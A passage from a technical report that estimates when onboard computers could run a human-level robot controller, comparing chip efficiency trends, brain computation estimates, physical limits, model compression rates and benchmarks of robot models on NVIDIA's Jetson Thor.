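| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 20 W | 3,571-fold | 2046 | 2057 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100 W | 7,143-fold | 2048 | 2060 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 20 W | 35,714-fold | 2052 | 2067 |

If chip efficiency doubles every two years, a date in the 2040s requires an estimate of 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and at that figure a 100 W chip arrives by about 2031 at either rate of improvement. Someone who expects 2045 because of power limits therefore has to believe that the brain does a lot of computing, that chips will improve slowly, or both. The date for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 20 W is 2046, which is within a year of Kurzweil's 2045 only by coincidence, because he based his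 date on the total output of computer factories.

Starting from a different chip makes little difference. Meta's MTIA, an AI chip that Rahman lists at 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, would bring the dates that assume a two-year doubling forward by about 14 months. Starting from Rubin would delay those dates by about a year, because efficiency has grown more slowly than that since 2022. A two-year doubling would have quadrupled the H100's efficiency by 2026, but the figures from gu-log imply a 2.7-fold gain.

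Using rated speeds is a bigger source of optimism. Epoch AI takes the specifications in its hardware database from datasheets, which list a chip's speed under ideal conditions. A controller that keeps half the chip's arithmetic units busy needs one more doubling of efficiency, which adds two or three years. One that spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, as many robot models do when they generate movements, may need several more doublings. The table also assumes that a 100 W chip can be as efficient as a 700 W one.

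The formula uses a fixed value for the required FLOP/s, but a smaller model with the same abilities would need fewer, even on the same chip.

### How precision changes the gap

The investment analyst Lyn Alden expects building humanoids with powerful computers and long running times to be harder than the move to electric cars. In another post, she takes the brain's computing power to be something like an exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and notes that the top supercomputers that reach this speed use about 20 MW. The brain uses 20 W, so by this comparison it is a million times as efficient. IFLScience reports the same comparison for the supercomputer Frontier.

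The power figure is about right. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) gives Frontier's efficiency as 62.68 billion FLOP/s per watt, which works out to 16 MW for an exaflop. But supercomputer rankings count operations at 64-bit precision. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions need that precision to keep rounding errors small, while neural networks work well with far fewer bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough to match the brain's signals.

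The gap shrinks a lot when AI chips do the same number of operations at lower precision:

| Hardware | Precision | Power for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Compared with 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top supercomputer | 64-bit | 20 MW | 1,000,000-fold |
| H100 chips | 16-bit | 710 kW | 36,000-fold |
| B200 chips | 4-bit | 110 kW | 5,500-fold |

The last row assumes that a chip does four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16. If efficiency doubles every two years from 2022, a million-fold gap closes in 2062 and a 36,000-fold gap in 2052. The forecast therefore shifts by ten years depending on which kind of arithmetic the forecaster counts.

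Precision explains only part of the difference between the first two rows, because the supercomputer's 20 MW also powers memory, networks and other equipment, while the H100 figure covers only the chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of the power in an AI data centre to graphics chips. At that share, H100s delivering an exaflop would need 1.8 MW in total, and the gap would be about 90,000-fold. A robot's computer will also have some of this overhead.

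The estimate of the brain's computing matters even more. Alden acknowledges that some estimates are only in the petaflops, or around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At exactly 10¹⁵, the gap between H100 chips and the brain is 36-fold. Her main conclusion still holds after all of these corrections. Data centres will have as much computing as a brain well before a human-sized robot can carry that much, because a data centre can use more power.

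### How much further transistors can go

The dates in the table are based on the assumption that efficiency keeps doubling until then. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the maximum efficiency that present transistor technology could reach.

They start from the minimum energy for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit. It doesn't rule out any row of the table. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 20 W, each operation gets 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, enough to erase almost 7,000 bits. A practical chip needs far more than the minimum, however, because a transistor that holds its state with so little energy will often flip by accident. Holding it reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. A chip also has to switch many transistors for each operation and charge the wires between them:

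energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up for each volt. For each term, Ho and colleagues chose a range from the best value they considered possible to one close to present practice. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in one operation, but real chips also need control circuits, so the range for transistors switching per operation is 30 to 3,000. For voltage, they allow 0.1 to 0.6 V, compared with about 0.7 V today. Voltage matters a lot because the formula squares it. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 V, but the difference between on and off becomes so small that correcting the errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

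They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. The circuitry needed to multiply numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so the limit at 16 bits is a sixteenth of the 4-bit limit, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. This is 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. At two years each, chips would reach the limit in about 2037, and at three years each in about 2045. At 16-bit precision, all the dates after 2037 in the two-year column therefore rely on progress beyond the central estimate of the limit. Lower precision helps, because it raises the limit faster than it raises the speed of present chips:

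| Computing and power | FLOP/s per watt needed | 16-bit (limit 2.9 × 10¹⁴) | 8-bit (limit 1.2 × 10¹⁵) | 4-bit (limit 4.7 × 10¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ in 100 W | 10¹³ | within | within | within |
| 10¹⁵ in 20 W | 5 × 10¹³ | within | within | within |
| 10¹⁶ in 100 W | 10¹⁴ | within | within | within |
| 10¹⁶ in 20 W | 5 × 10¹⁴ | beyond | within | within |
| 10¹⁷ in 100 W | 10¹⁵ | beyond | just within | within |
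| 10¹⁷ in 20 W | 5 × 10¹⁵ | beyond | beyond | just beyond |
| 10¹⁸ in 100 W | 10¹⁶ | beyond | beyond | beyond |
| 10¹⁸ in 20 W | 5 × 10¹⁶ | beyond | beyond | beyond |

The 8-bit limit follows from the same rule about the length of numbers. If Carlsmith is right that 8 bits are enough, a controller that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could barely run on 100 W, at about the time the technology stops improving. To run on 20 W, it would need about four times the central estimate of the efficiency limit.

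These boundaries are approximate because the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, a factor of five in either direction. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that 16-bit chips could deliver 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is roughly one in five on 100 W and about one in 25 on 20 W.

The estimate understates the energy needed for memory because Ho and colleagues, who wanted an upper limit on efficiency, mostly counted the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. They put a 16-bit operation in present hardware at about 150 femtojoules and reading one bit from a separate memory chip at about 5,000. Reading a 16-bit parameter therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. At that rate, 100 W is enough to read 2.5 TB a second, with nothing left for arithmetic. Cannell's simulated brain, which has to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, would need 4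 kW for its memory alone.

Chipmakers may also stop short of the limit. The spacing between transistor gates was about 48 nanometres on the most advanced chips when the study appeared, and the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite forecasts 38 nanometres by 2037. Their most optimistic case assumes 2.5 nanometres. If transistors shrink as slowly as the roadmap forecasts, efficiency gains would have to come from lower voltages and simpler circuits.

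In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that much more was possible, and that computers using electrons for switching could improve by a factor of 10¹¹. According to Koomey and colleagues, they had improved by a factor of 40,000 by the time of their study, which would leave a factor of 2.5 million. The limit calculated by Ho and colleagues applies to the present way of building chips. It excludes several designs that could beat it, including reversible computers, circuits that carry signals as light, and chips that compute inside their memory. The later dates in the table are therefore possible only if engineers find a different way to build chips.

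### Cannell's case that the brain is near the physical limit

Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limit of energy efficiency for a machine of its kind. If so, a computer that did the same processing on 20 W would also have to be close to that limit.

His argument calculates the minimum energy for the brain's wiring and for its synapses. He puts the energy needed to move one bit reliably along one nanometre of wire at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, and he assumes that it carries 10 bits a second on average:

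10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits a second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 W

For the synapses, Cannell counts 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. The brain represents numbers by amounts of charge, and random variation in these amounts limits its precision. He estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles and 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication. This adds 0.1 to 1 W, which brings the minimum to between 1 and 2 W. He assumes that the brain spends about 10 W on computing and concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

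The wire figure is realistic for present chips. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, according to Ho and colleagues, and charging such a wire to 1 V takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, which matches Cannell's figure. The figure is less convincing as a limit, because the energy falls with the square of the voltage, so a wire at 0.1 V would need only a hundredth as much. One reader of Cannell's essay pointed out that an ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 W at each end. If it carries that much in both directions, it uses 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's figure.

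Another reader objected that Cannell had measured only how efficiently the brain does its own processing, much of which may be unnecessary for the tasks people care about. If so, a machine could do those tasks with less processing. Cannell replied that a system running on conventional computers could hardly do everything the brain does with several orders of magnitude less energy. His argument applies less strictly to a robot that mainly has to see, move and follow instructions, because it doesn't need all of a person's abilities.

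His explanation of why graphics chips are so far behind is better supported. A synapse stores and uses a connection's strength in the same place, so only the outputs of neurons have to travel. A graphics chip has to fetch the connection strengths, and there are about 10,000 times as many of those as there are neuron outputs.

### Computing inside the memory

Some engineers therefore build hardware that works more like the brain. UVA School of Data Science's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* says that this approach, called neuromorphic AI, could significantly reduce AI's energy use. One version stores each parameter as the conductance of a small electronic component. When the chip applies a voltage to the component, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the chip multiplies by the parameter without fetching it from separate memory.

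Cannell collected measured and predicted energy use for analog chips like these. Most came to about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation at under 8 bits, and the best reached about 10⁻¹⁵ at under 4 bits. That is about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second per watt. The H100 achieves about 2.8 × 10¹² at 8 bits if its speed doubles when the precision halves, so most of these designs would be about 36 times as efficient. With 100 W, a robot could do 10¹⁶ operations a second on a typical analog chip and 10¹⁷ on the best.

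These chips need much more energy to compute with higher precision. By Cannell's formula, each additional bit takes four times as many charged particles and so about four times as much energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much energy, compared with about four times for a digital circuit. Some of the figures for these chips are predictions, and all of them are for single operations, so they are weak evidence about how much power a complete robot controller would use. But they do show that efficiency could keep improving past the limit Ho and colleagues found for ordinary chips.

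### Byrnes's objection and the battery

Byrnes objects that energy efficiency hardly matters for AI, because electricity is cheap. A human-level AI that needed 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kW. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what American industry paid in 2023, that electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the wage of the person the AI replaced.

Chip prices support him. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also argues that companies willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

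Even cheap electricity can be hard to get. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar, because new data centres have trouble getting enough power. The shortage limits how many AIs a company can run at once, but it doesn't prevent the company from running a single inefficient one, which is all Byrnes's argument requires.

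A robot can't buy more power in the same way. A 20 kW computer would empty a 2 kWh battery in six minutes, and the robot would have to get rid of as much heat as about 15 small electric heaters produce. Much smaller differences in efficiency also matter. If the computer in the humanoid from the first section needed 1,000 W instead of 100 W, electricity would cost only 9 cents more an hour, but the battery would last about an hour and a half instead of five hours.

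## Smaller models for the same ability, 2023 to 2026

Even without better chips, a controller can come closer to fitting if engineers find a way to do the same job with fewer operations. For language models, these reductions have recently outpaced progress in chips. Applying the combined rate from one well-known study to the calculation in the previous section moves a date of 2046 to about 2032. But that study tested models on written questions, and it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to controlling a body.

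### Distillation, quantisation and mixture-of-experts

In distillation, engineers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters needs about a tenth of the memory and a tenth of the operations per token. Distillation can also improve a model without changing its size. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the 33-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on the outputs of its much larger R1, and this student scored 62%. The student learned from R1 to write out its reasoning before it answers, so it needs more operations for each answer.

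*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that compressing a model through distillation or pruning (removing less useful parameters) usually left the smaller model with less ability per parameter than the original.

Quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 cuts its memory to a quarter. The number of operations stays the same, but each takes less energy. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested eight models and found that 4-bit versions used 3 to 3.5 times less energy. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points each time the precision halved. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits still scored slightly higher on a graduate-level test than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (49.0% against 48.5%), and it needs less memory (7 GB against 8 GB). A forecast that already uses a chip's 4-bit speed includes the saving from quantisation and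 can't count it again.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, from 2023, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 12.9 billion per token, so a token takes about 26 billion operations instead of 94 billion. The machine still has to store all 47 billion parameters, which take about 24 GB at 4 bits each. When the model generates one token at a time, the chip reads only the experts that token uses, which saves time and energy. Much of that saving disappears when a robot processes a camera image as hundreds of tokens, because together they use most of the experts.

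### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, studied how many of the questions people send to data centres a local machine could answer. They gave over a million questions, including real ChatGPT prompts, reasoning problems and exam questions, to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters at a time. An answer to a chat prompt counted as a success if another language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. Answers to the other questions had to be correct.

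Their measure, intelligence per watt, is the success rate divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. They calculated it for the best local model and machine of each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Machine | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
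| Power implied by the results | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. A higher success rate accounts for a factor of 3.1 and lower power for a factor of 1.7. The study attributes these gains to better models and better chips.

The factor of 3.1 measures the increase in questions answered, not a reduction in the computing needed to answer the same questions. Another increase of that size is impossible, because going from 71.3% to 100% would be a factor of only 1.4. The 2025 model is also larger than the 2023 one. Its 120 billion parameters take about 60 GB at 4 bits, and it runs locally because the Apple machine has 128 GB of memory.

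Scores per watt also don't account for time. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, an iPhone scored about seven times as high per watt as the M4 Max, but it took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. Per joule, it scored only twice as high. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the trend per joule, they found an 18-fold gain, with chips accounting for a factor of 5.9.

Their results allow a rough comparison at fixed ability. Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with 4 billion parameters, answered about 49% of the questions, more than twice Mixtral's share. It does about a third as many operations per token and needs a twelfth of the memory. That means the operations per token for Mixtral's level of ability halved every 14 months or faster. The reduction in operations per answer is smaller, and may be zero, because Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning on the harder questions.

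### Ability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues measured how many parameters a given test score takes. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to predict how larger models of the same kind would score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then defined a model's density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has

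A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, a trend Sun Maosong's team calls the densing law. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched a 7-billion-parameter one released about four months earlier. The version of the study published in a journal in 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls 11-fold a year.

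The rate looks somewhat slower when measured by price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper computing and competition between sellers contribute to that fall, so better models account for only part of it.

The densing law can't continue for long. If it held for five years, the abilities of a 7-billion-parameter model would fit into about 50,000 parameters, far fewer than the 10 million in the network that keeps Figure's robot balanced. Some of the gain so far probably comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues assume the reference models learn from a trillion tokens of text, so a developer who trains a small model on much more text raises its density. Developers can't keep multiplying the amount of training text, because the supply is limited.

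### From the data centre to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card performed as well as the best models overall had 6 to 12 months earlier. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic runs in data centres, scored 60% on GPQA Diamond and 77% on a broader knowledge test. Qwen3 14B matched both scores in April 2025, and its parameters take up only 7 GB at 4 bits each.

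Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. It has since reported that, from January 2026, the best open models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many open models are too large for a gaming card, so this figure doesn't show that the lag for consumer hardware has shortened.

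A robot's computer would also have less power available than a gaming card does. A model that needs the full capacity of a 450 W RTX 4090 would need a 4.5-fold gain in efficiency to run on 100 W.

### The adjusted date

In the previous section, chips take about 24 years to close a 3,600-fold gap in efficiency, which gives a date of 2046 for a controller that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 20 W. A 5.3-fold gain in two years is one doubling every ten months. At that pace, the gap would close in just under ten years, in 2032.

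This shortcut treats the higher success rate as if it were a saving in computing. A sounder method is to combine the rate at which chips improve with the rate at which the computing needed for a fixed ability falls:

combined doubling time = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ chip doubling time + 1 ÷ model halving time)

With chips doubling their efficiency every two years from 2022, a requirement that starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives these dates:

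| Computing needed for the same ability | Date on 100 W | Date on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2041 | 2046 |
| Halves every 4 years | 2035 | 2038 |
| Halves every 2 years | 2031 | 2034 |
| Halves every 14 months (Mixtral to Qwen3-4B, per token) | 2029 | 2031 |
| Halves every 3.5 months (densing law) | 2024 | 2025 |

Even modest progress in models makes the date depend much less on how fast chips improve. If chip efficiency doubles every three years instead of every two, the 20 W date in the first row moves from 2046 to 2057. In the row where the requirement halves every two years, the date moves only from 2034 to 2036.

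Smaller models could also make up for a physical limit on chips' energy efficiency. In the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, transistor-based chips can become at most 207 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit precision. A chip at that limit would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W, which would be enough for the controller if smaller models cut its requirement 17-fold from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

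The problem with this calculation is that it applies rates of progress from language models to a starting figure, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, that comes from estimates of the brain. Carlsmith's estimate already assumes good software, so reducing it further assumes that engineers will write software more efficient than the brain's. Byrnes thinks they can, by a factor of perhaps 100. But today's methods might need far more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to control a body at human level, in which case the first years of progress would only bring them down to the brain's level.

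The measured reductions in model size also apply to abilities that some model already had. Developers already knew that a machine could reach Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores when they matched them with a 14-billion-parameter model, and a student model can learn from a teacher model only once the teacher exists. No model yet controls a body as well as a person does, so there is no model at that level to shrink. This may be why the densing law gives dates that have already passed.

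Epoch AI's lag gives another way to estimate the date. Suppose a model in a data centre first controls a body at human level in 2035. If the lag holds, a gaming card could run an equally good model by 2036. Cutting the power from 450 W to 100 W would take another two years if the power needed halves every ten months, or a little over four years from chip progress alone. The controller would then fit on the robot in about 2038 to 2040. Most of the uncertainty is in the 2035 date, which depends more on robotics research than on chips.

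### Facts, long tasks and moving bodies

The model size needed has fallen much less for some abilities than for others. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that can't be deduced, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Picking one year out of five centuries takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier research found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. Across 100 open models, Li found no significant improvement over time in how much factual knowledge models of a given size stored. The estimated trend was about a tenth of what the densing law would predict. In mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge depended more on the total number of parameters than on the number in use, so this design reduces the number of operations but does little to reduce the memory needed for facts.

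Li works alone at a company, Pine AI, and other researchers may not get the same result. A robot could also look up the age of a museum in a database. It has less time to look up how a wet glass slips or which way a cupboard door opens. It is unclear whether such knowledge compresses as reasoning does or takes up space as facts do.

Progress on hard problems has also been uneven. Saad-Falcon and colleagues looked separately at queries that only models above 20 billion parameters could handle. Between 2023 and 2025, local models' success rate on these queries rose from 18% to 93% for chat, but only from 8% to 32% for reasoning.

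Long tasks are harder still. GPT-OSS-120B, which succeeded on 71% of single questions, completed 28% of 80 multi-step tasks at a computer's command line. It completed 30% on eight data-centre chips, so the local machine was not the main cause. The sample is small, but the problem matters for housework, because a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time.

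Robots also have less time to respond than the language models in the study, which could write up to about 32,000 tokens before finishing an answer. Some small models scored high because of this kind of long reasoning. A robot can reason at length when it plans its tasks for the morning, but not in the tenth of a second between updates to a movement.

Robot makers use the same methods to reduce the computing their models need. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025) describes one system that distils a robot model into a smaller version, and another that transfers a small model's motor skills into a 7-billion-parameter model that processes images and language. *QuantVLA* (2026) lists several compact designs, including TinyVLA and SmolVLA, and proposes a way to quantise existing models without retraining them.

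But *DA-PTQ* (2026) reports that robot models are generally growing fast, both in the part that interprets the scene and in the part that generates movements. Efficiency could still be rising, since developers may be using the gains to make models more capable, as they did with GPT-OSS-120B. To measure a halving time for robots, researchers would have to run successive models on the same physical tasks and record the smallest one that passes each year.

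## What a robot can carry and run in 2025 and 2026

Robot models with a few billion parameters can run on a computer that a humanoid can carry, though often slowly. Some larger models still need more computing power than that. For example, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to control a robot in real time. Robot makers disagree about whether to design models that fit on the robot or to run them in a data centre. If running them in a data centre works well enough, a human-level controller may never have to fit in the body.

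### Jetson Thor and its rivals

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, on sale since August 2025, is the leading computer made for robots. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the module measures 10 by 8.7 cm and reaches 2.07 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 4-bit precision. That speed requires "sparse" arithmetic, where the chip skips parameters that equal zero, so it applies only to models with zeros in the right places. For other models, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives half that speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

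The table compares two versions of Thor with the H100 data-centre chip and an AMD chip that can also run robot models. Efficiency is calculated at the top of each chip's power range.

| Computer | FLOP/s at 16 bits | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W | 2.1 × 10¹² |
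| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 0.6 × 10¹⁴ | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 45–120 W | 0.5 × 10¹² |
| H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² |

Thor does about 1.4 times as many operations per watt as the H100, which is three years older. The dates calculated from chip efficiency assumed that a small chip can be as efficient as a large one, and Thor's efficiency supports that assumption. But a 1.4-fold gain in three years is slower than even a doubling every three years.

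A computer with Thor's efficiency would do about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits on 100 W, twice Moravec's estimate for the brain. At 8 bits it would do 4 × 10¹⁴. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was probably enough. Reaching that at 8 bits would take a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, which would come in 2028 or 2029 if efficiency doubles every two or three years.

Thor's weakness is memory bandwidth. It reads 2.1 GB per second per watt, while the H100 reads 4.8. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Thor's low-power memory, which is much slower than the memory in data-centre chips.

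NVIDIA claims that Thor has 7.5 times the computing speed of its predecessor, the Jetson AGX Orin, and 3.5 times the energy efficiency. The efficiency gain is smaller because the maximum power rose from 60 to 130 W. Part of both gains comes from lower precision, because the comparison uses Thor's 4-bit rating and Orin's 8-bit rating of 275 trillion operations a second. At equal precision, efficiency rose only about 1.75-fold in three years, which is a doubling every 3.7 years.

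How much faster Thor is than Orin in practice depends on the model. In Maheshwari's tests, Thor was 1.3 times as fast as Orin on an 8-billion-parameter language model, 4.7 times as fast on a 32-billion-parameter one, and 2.7 times as fast on the robot model GR00T N1.5.

NVIDIA (2025) names Figure, Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among Thor's early adopters. Tesla designs its own chips for its Optimus humanoid, and Qualcomm sells processors for robots. AI Infra Summit's *Quadric Runs Pi-0.5 6–10× More Efficiently Than NVIDIA's Jetson Thor* reports a claim by Quadric, a chip designer, that its technology runs the robot model π0.5 with 6 to 10 times Thor's efficiency. That would be about three doublings, but Quadric is making the claim about its own product.

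### Slow planning and fast action

Robot makers can get more out of a small computer by running a controller's layers at different speeds. Chiam and colleagues call the large, slow one the planning layer and the small, fast one the action layer. The action layer keeps using the latest plan while the planning layer works on the next one.

Jiang and colleagues calculated how many more movement updates π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, could produce on Thor if it interpreted the scene less often. Interpreting the scene takes 20.3 ms, and processing the images and generating a movement takes 32.3 ms. Running everything in sequence gives 19 updates a second. Interpreting the scene only five times a second takes about 100 ms, which leaves 900 ms of each second, enough for 28 movement updates.

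The benefit grows with the size of the planner. If the planner took ten times as long, running the two parts in sequence would give only four updates a second. Running that planner once a second would leave time for 25 movement updates, though each would follow a plan that could be a second old or more.

Developers have made different choices about where these layers run:

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Updates per second |
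|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix (2025) | 7 billion for planning, 80 million for action | On the robot | 7–9 for planning, 200 for action |
| NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Can run on Thor | About 8, or 22 after optimisation |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 | 5 billion | One H100 off the robot | Not stated |
| NVIDIA's DreamZero | 14 billion | Two GB200 chips off the robot | About 7 |

In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs entirely on the robot, but Chiam and colleagues expect Google and NVIDIA to do most of a robot's planning in data centres.

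DreamZero, a world action model, needs so much computing because it generates a video of the predicted future, starting from random noise and removing some of it in each pass through the network. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes how DreamZero's developers cut its response time from 5.7 seconds to 150 ms. They reused intermediate results between passes, stored the parameters at 4 bits and retrained the model to need fewer passes. A second chip contributed less than a factor of two, so most of the 38-fold speedup came from software. Chips that double in speed every two years would take about ten years to match that speedup.

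### Response times on Thor

*VLA-HWBench* measured 18 open robot models on Thor with the software their developers released. It tested one model with two methods of generating movements, making 19 configurations in total. One call to a model took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. Ten configurations produced movements as fast as a simulated robot used them, at 20 a second. Several of these kept up only because each call produced a long sequence of movements.

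The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another, at about 30 ms each. Its 3.75 billion parameters occupy 7.5 GB at 16 bits, and Thor takes at least 27 ms to read them for each token. Memory bandwidth therefore explains nearly all of the delay, and faster arithmetic would hardly help. GR00T N1.7 is almost as large but 53 times as fast because it generates a whole sequence of movements at once and refines it in a few passes.

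Better software can make a robot model run much faster on the same computer. In *VLA-HWBench*, compiling π0.5, switching to software built for robot models and lowering the model's precision made it 7.2 times as fast. GR00T N1.7 became 2.6 times as fast. Preparing the camera images on the main processor then took 39% of the time for each GR00T call, up from 12%, so speeding up only the graphics chip's share of the work would bring smaller gains. The fastest software for Thor supports only these two models.

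Other measurements of π0.5 give similar times. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports 127 ms on Thor and 310 ms on Orin. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) reports 144 ms on Thor, 440 ms on Orin and about 60 ms on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020.

Pohland and colleagues also tested whether these delays affect the work. Two robot arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. π0.5 succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts on both the data-centre A100 and Thor, but in only 30% on Orin. On Orin, the arms ran out of movements before the next sequence was ready, so they stopped and started, and often dropped the tape or failed to pick it up.

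A working robot has to map, plan and navigate as well as handle objects. Pohland and colleagues found that the programs for these four tasks, together with the operating system, needed at least 50 GB of memory. The programs fit on Thor but not on the 32 GB version of Orin used in the tests.

Thor can also stay within 100 W. The same study calculated battery life for Stretch 3, a wheeled, one-armed robot with a 216 Wh battery and motors and sensors that draw 30 W. If a 6 W board that only sends data replaced the onboard computer, the robot would run up to 160% longer. The battery would last 6 hours, compared with about 2.3 hours with Thor, which implies that Thor draws about 64 W on average.

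Cooling may be harder inside a humanoid than in a laboratory, because a computer enclosed in a torso beside a battery has less air to cool it. In *LoopQ* (2026), a Thor at maximum power settings stayed below about 56 °C and did not slow down, but its fan ran at full speed throughout.

### The gap between the hardware and larger models

The models behind these results are still far from human-level control. In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, a 2026 paper for the VLSI Symposium on chip design, Huang, Jiang and colleagues analysed π0, GR00T N1.6 and DreamZero on modern hardware. They concluded that smooth and responsive humanoid dexterity needs substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and energy efficiency than current systems provide, and asked chip designers to help close the gap.

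The earlier study by Jiang and colleagues gives an idea of its size. They calculated the best possible speed for π0 and for hypothetical larger versions, all at 16 bits:

| Model | Updates per second on Thor | On a B100 data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| π0, 2.7 billion parameters | 19 | 314 |
| Larger version, 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 74 |
| Larger version, 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 40 |
| Larger version, 81 billion | Does not fit | 9.6 |
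| π0 with a record of 1,000 past moments | 1.3 | 12 |

The last row matters for housework because π0 acts only on what its cameras currently show. A robot that has to remember where it put the lid needs a record of the past, and rereading that record for every movement takes time. A summary would be much smaller, but the robot would need a way to select what to keep.

Jiang and colleagues assume that Thor does 400 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, while *VLA-HWBench* lists 258 trillion. The difference should hardly affect the table, because memory bandwidth is the main limit on Thor in their calculation. For the same reason, storing parameters at 4 bits could raise the 16.7-billion-parameter version from 2.1 to about 8 updates a second, close to the 10 that researchers consider acceptable.

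### A trillion parameters in a robot

Suppose human-level control needs a planner on the scale of the largest language models, with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB, almost four times Thor's memory.

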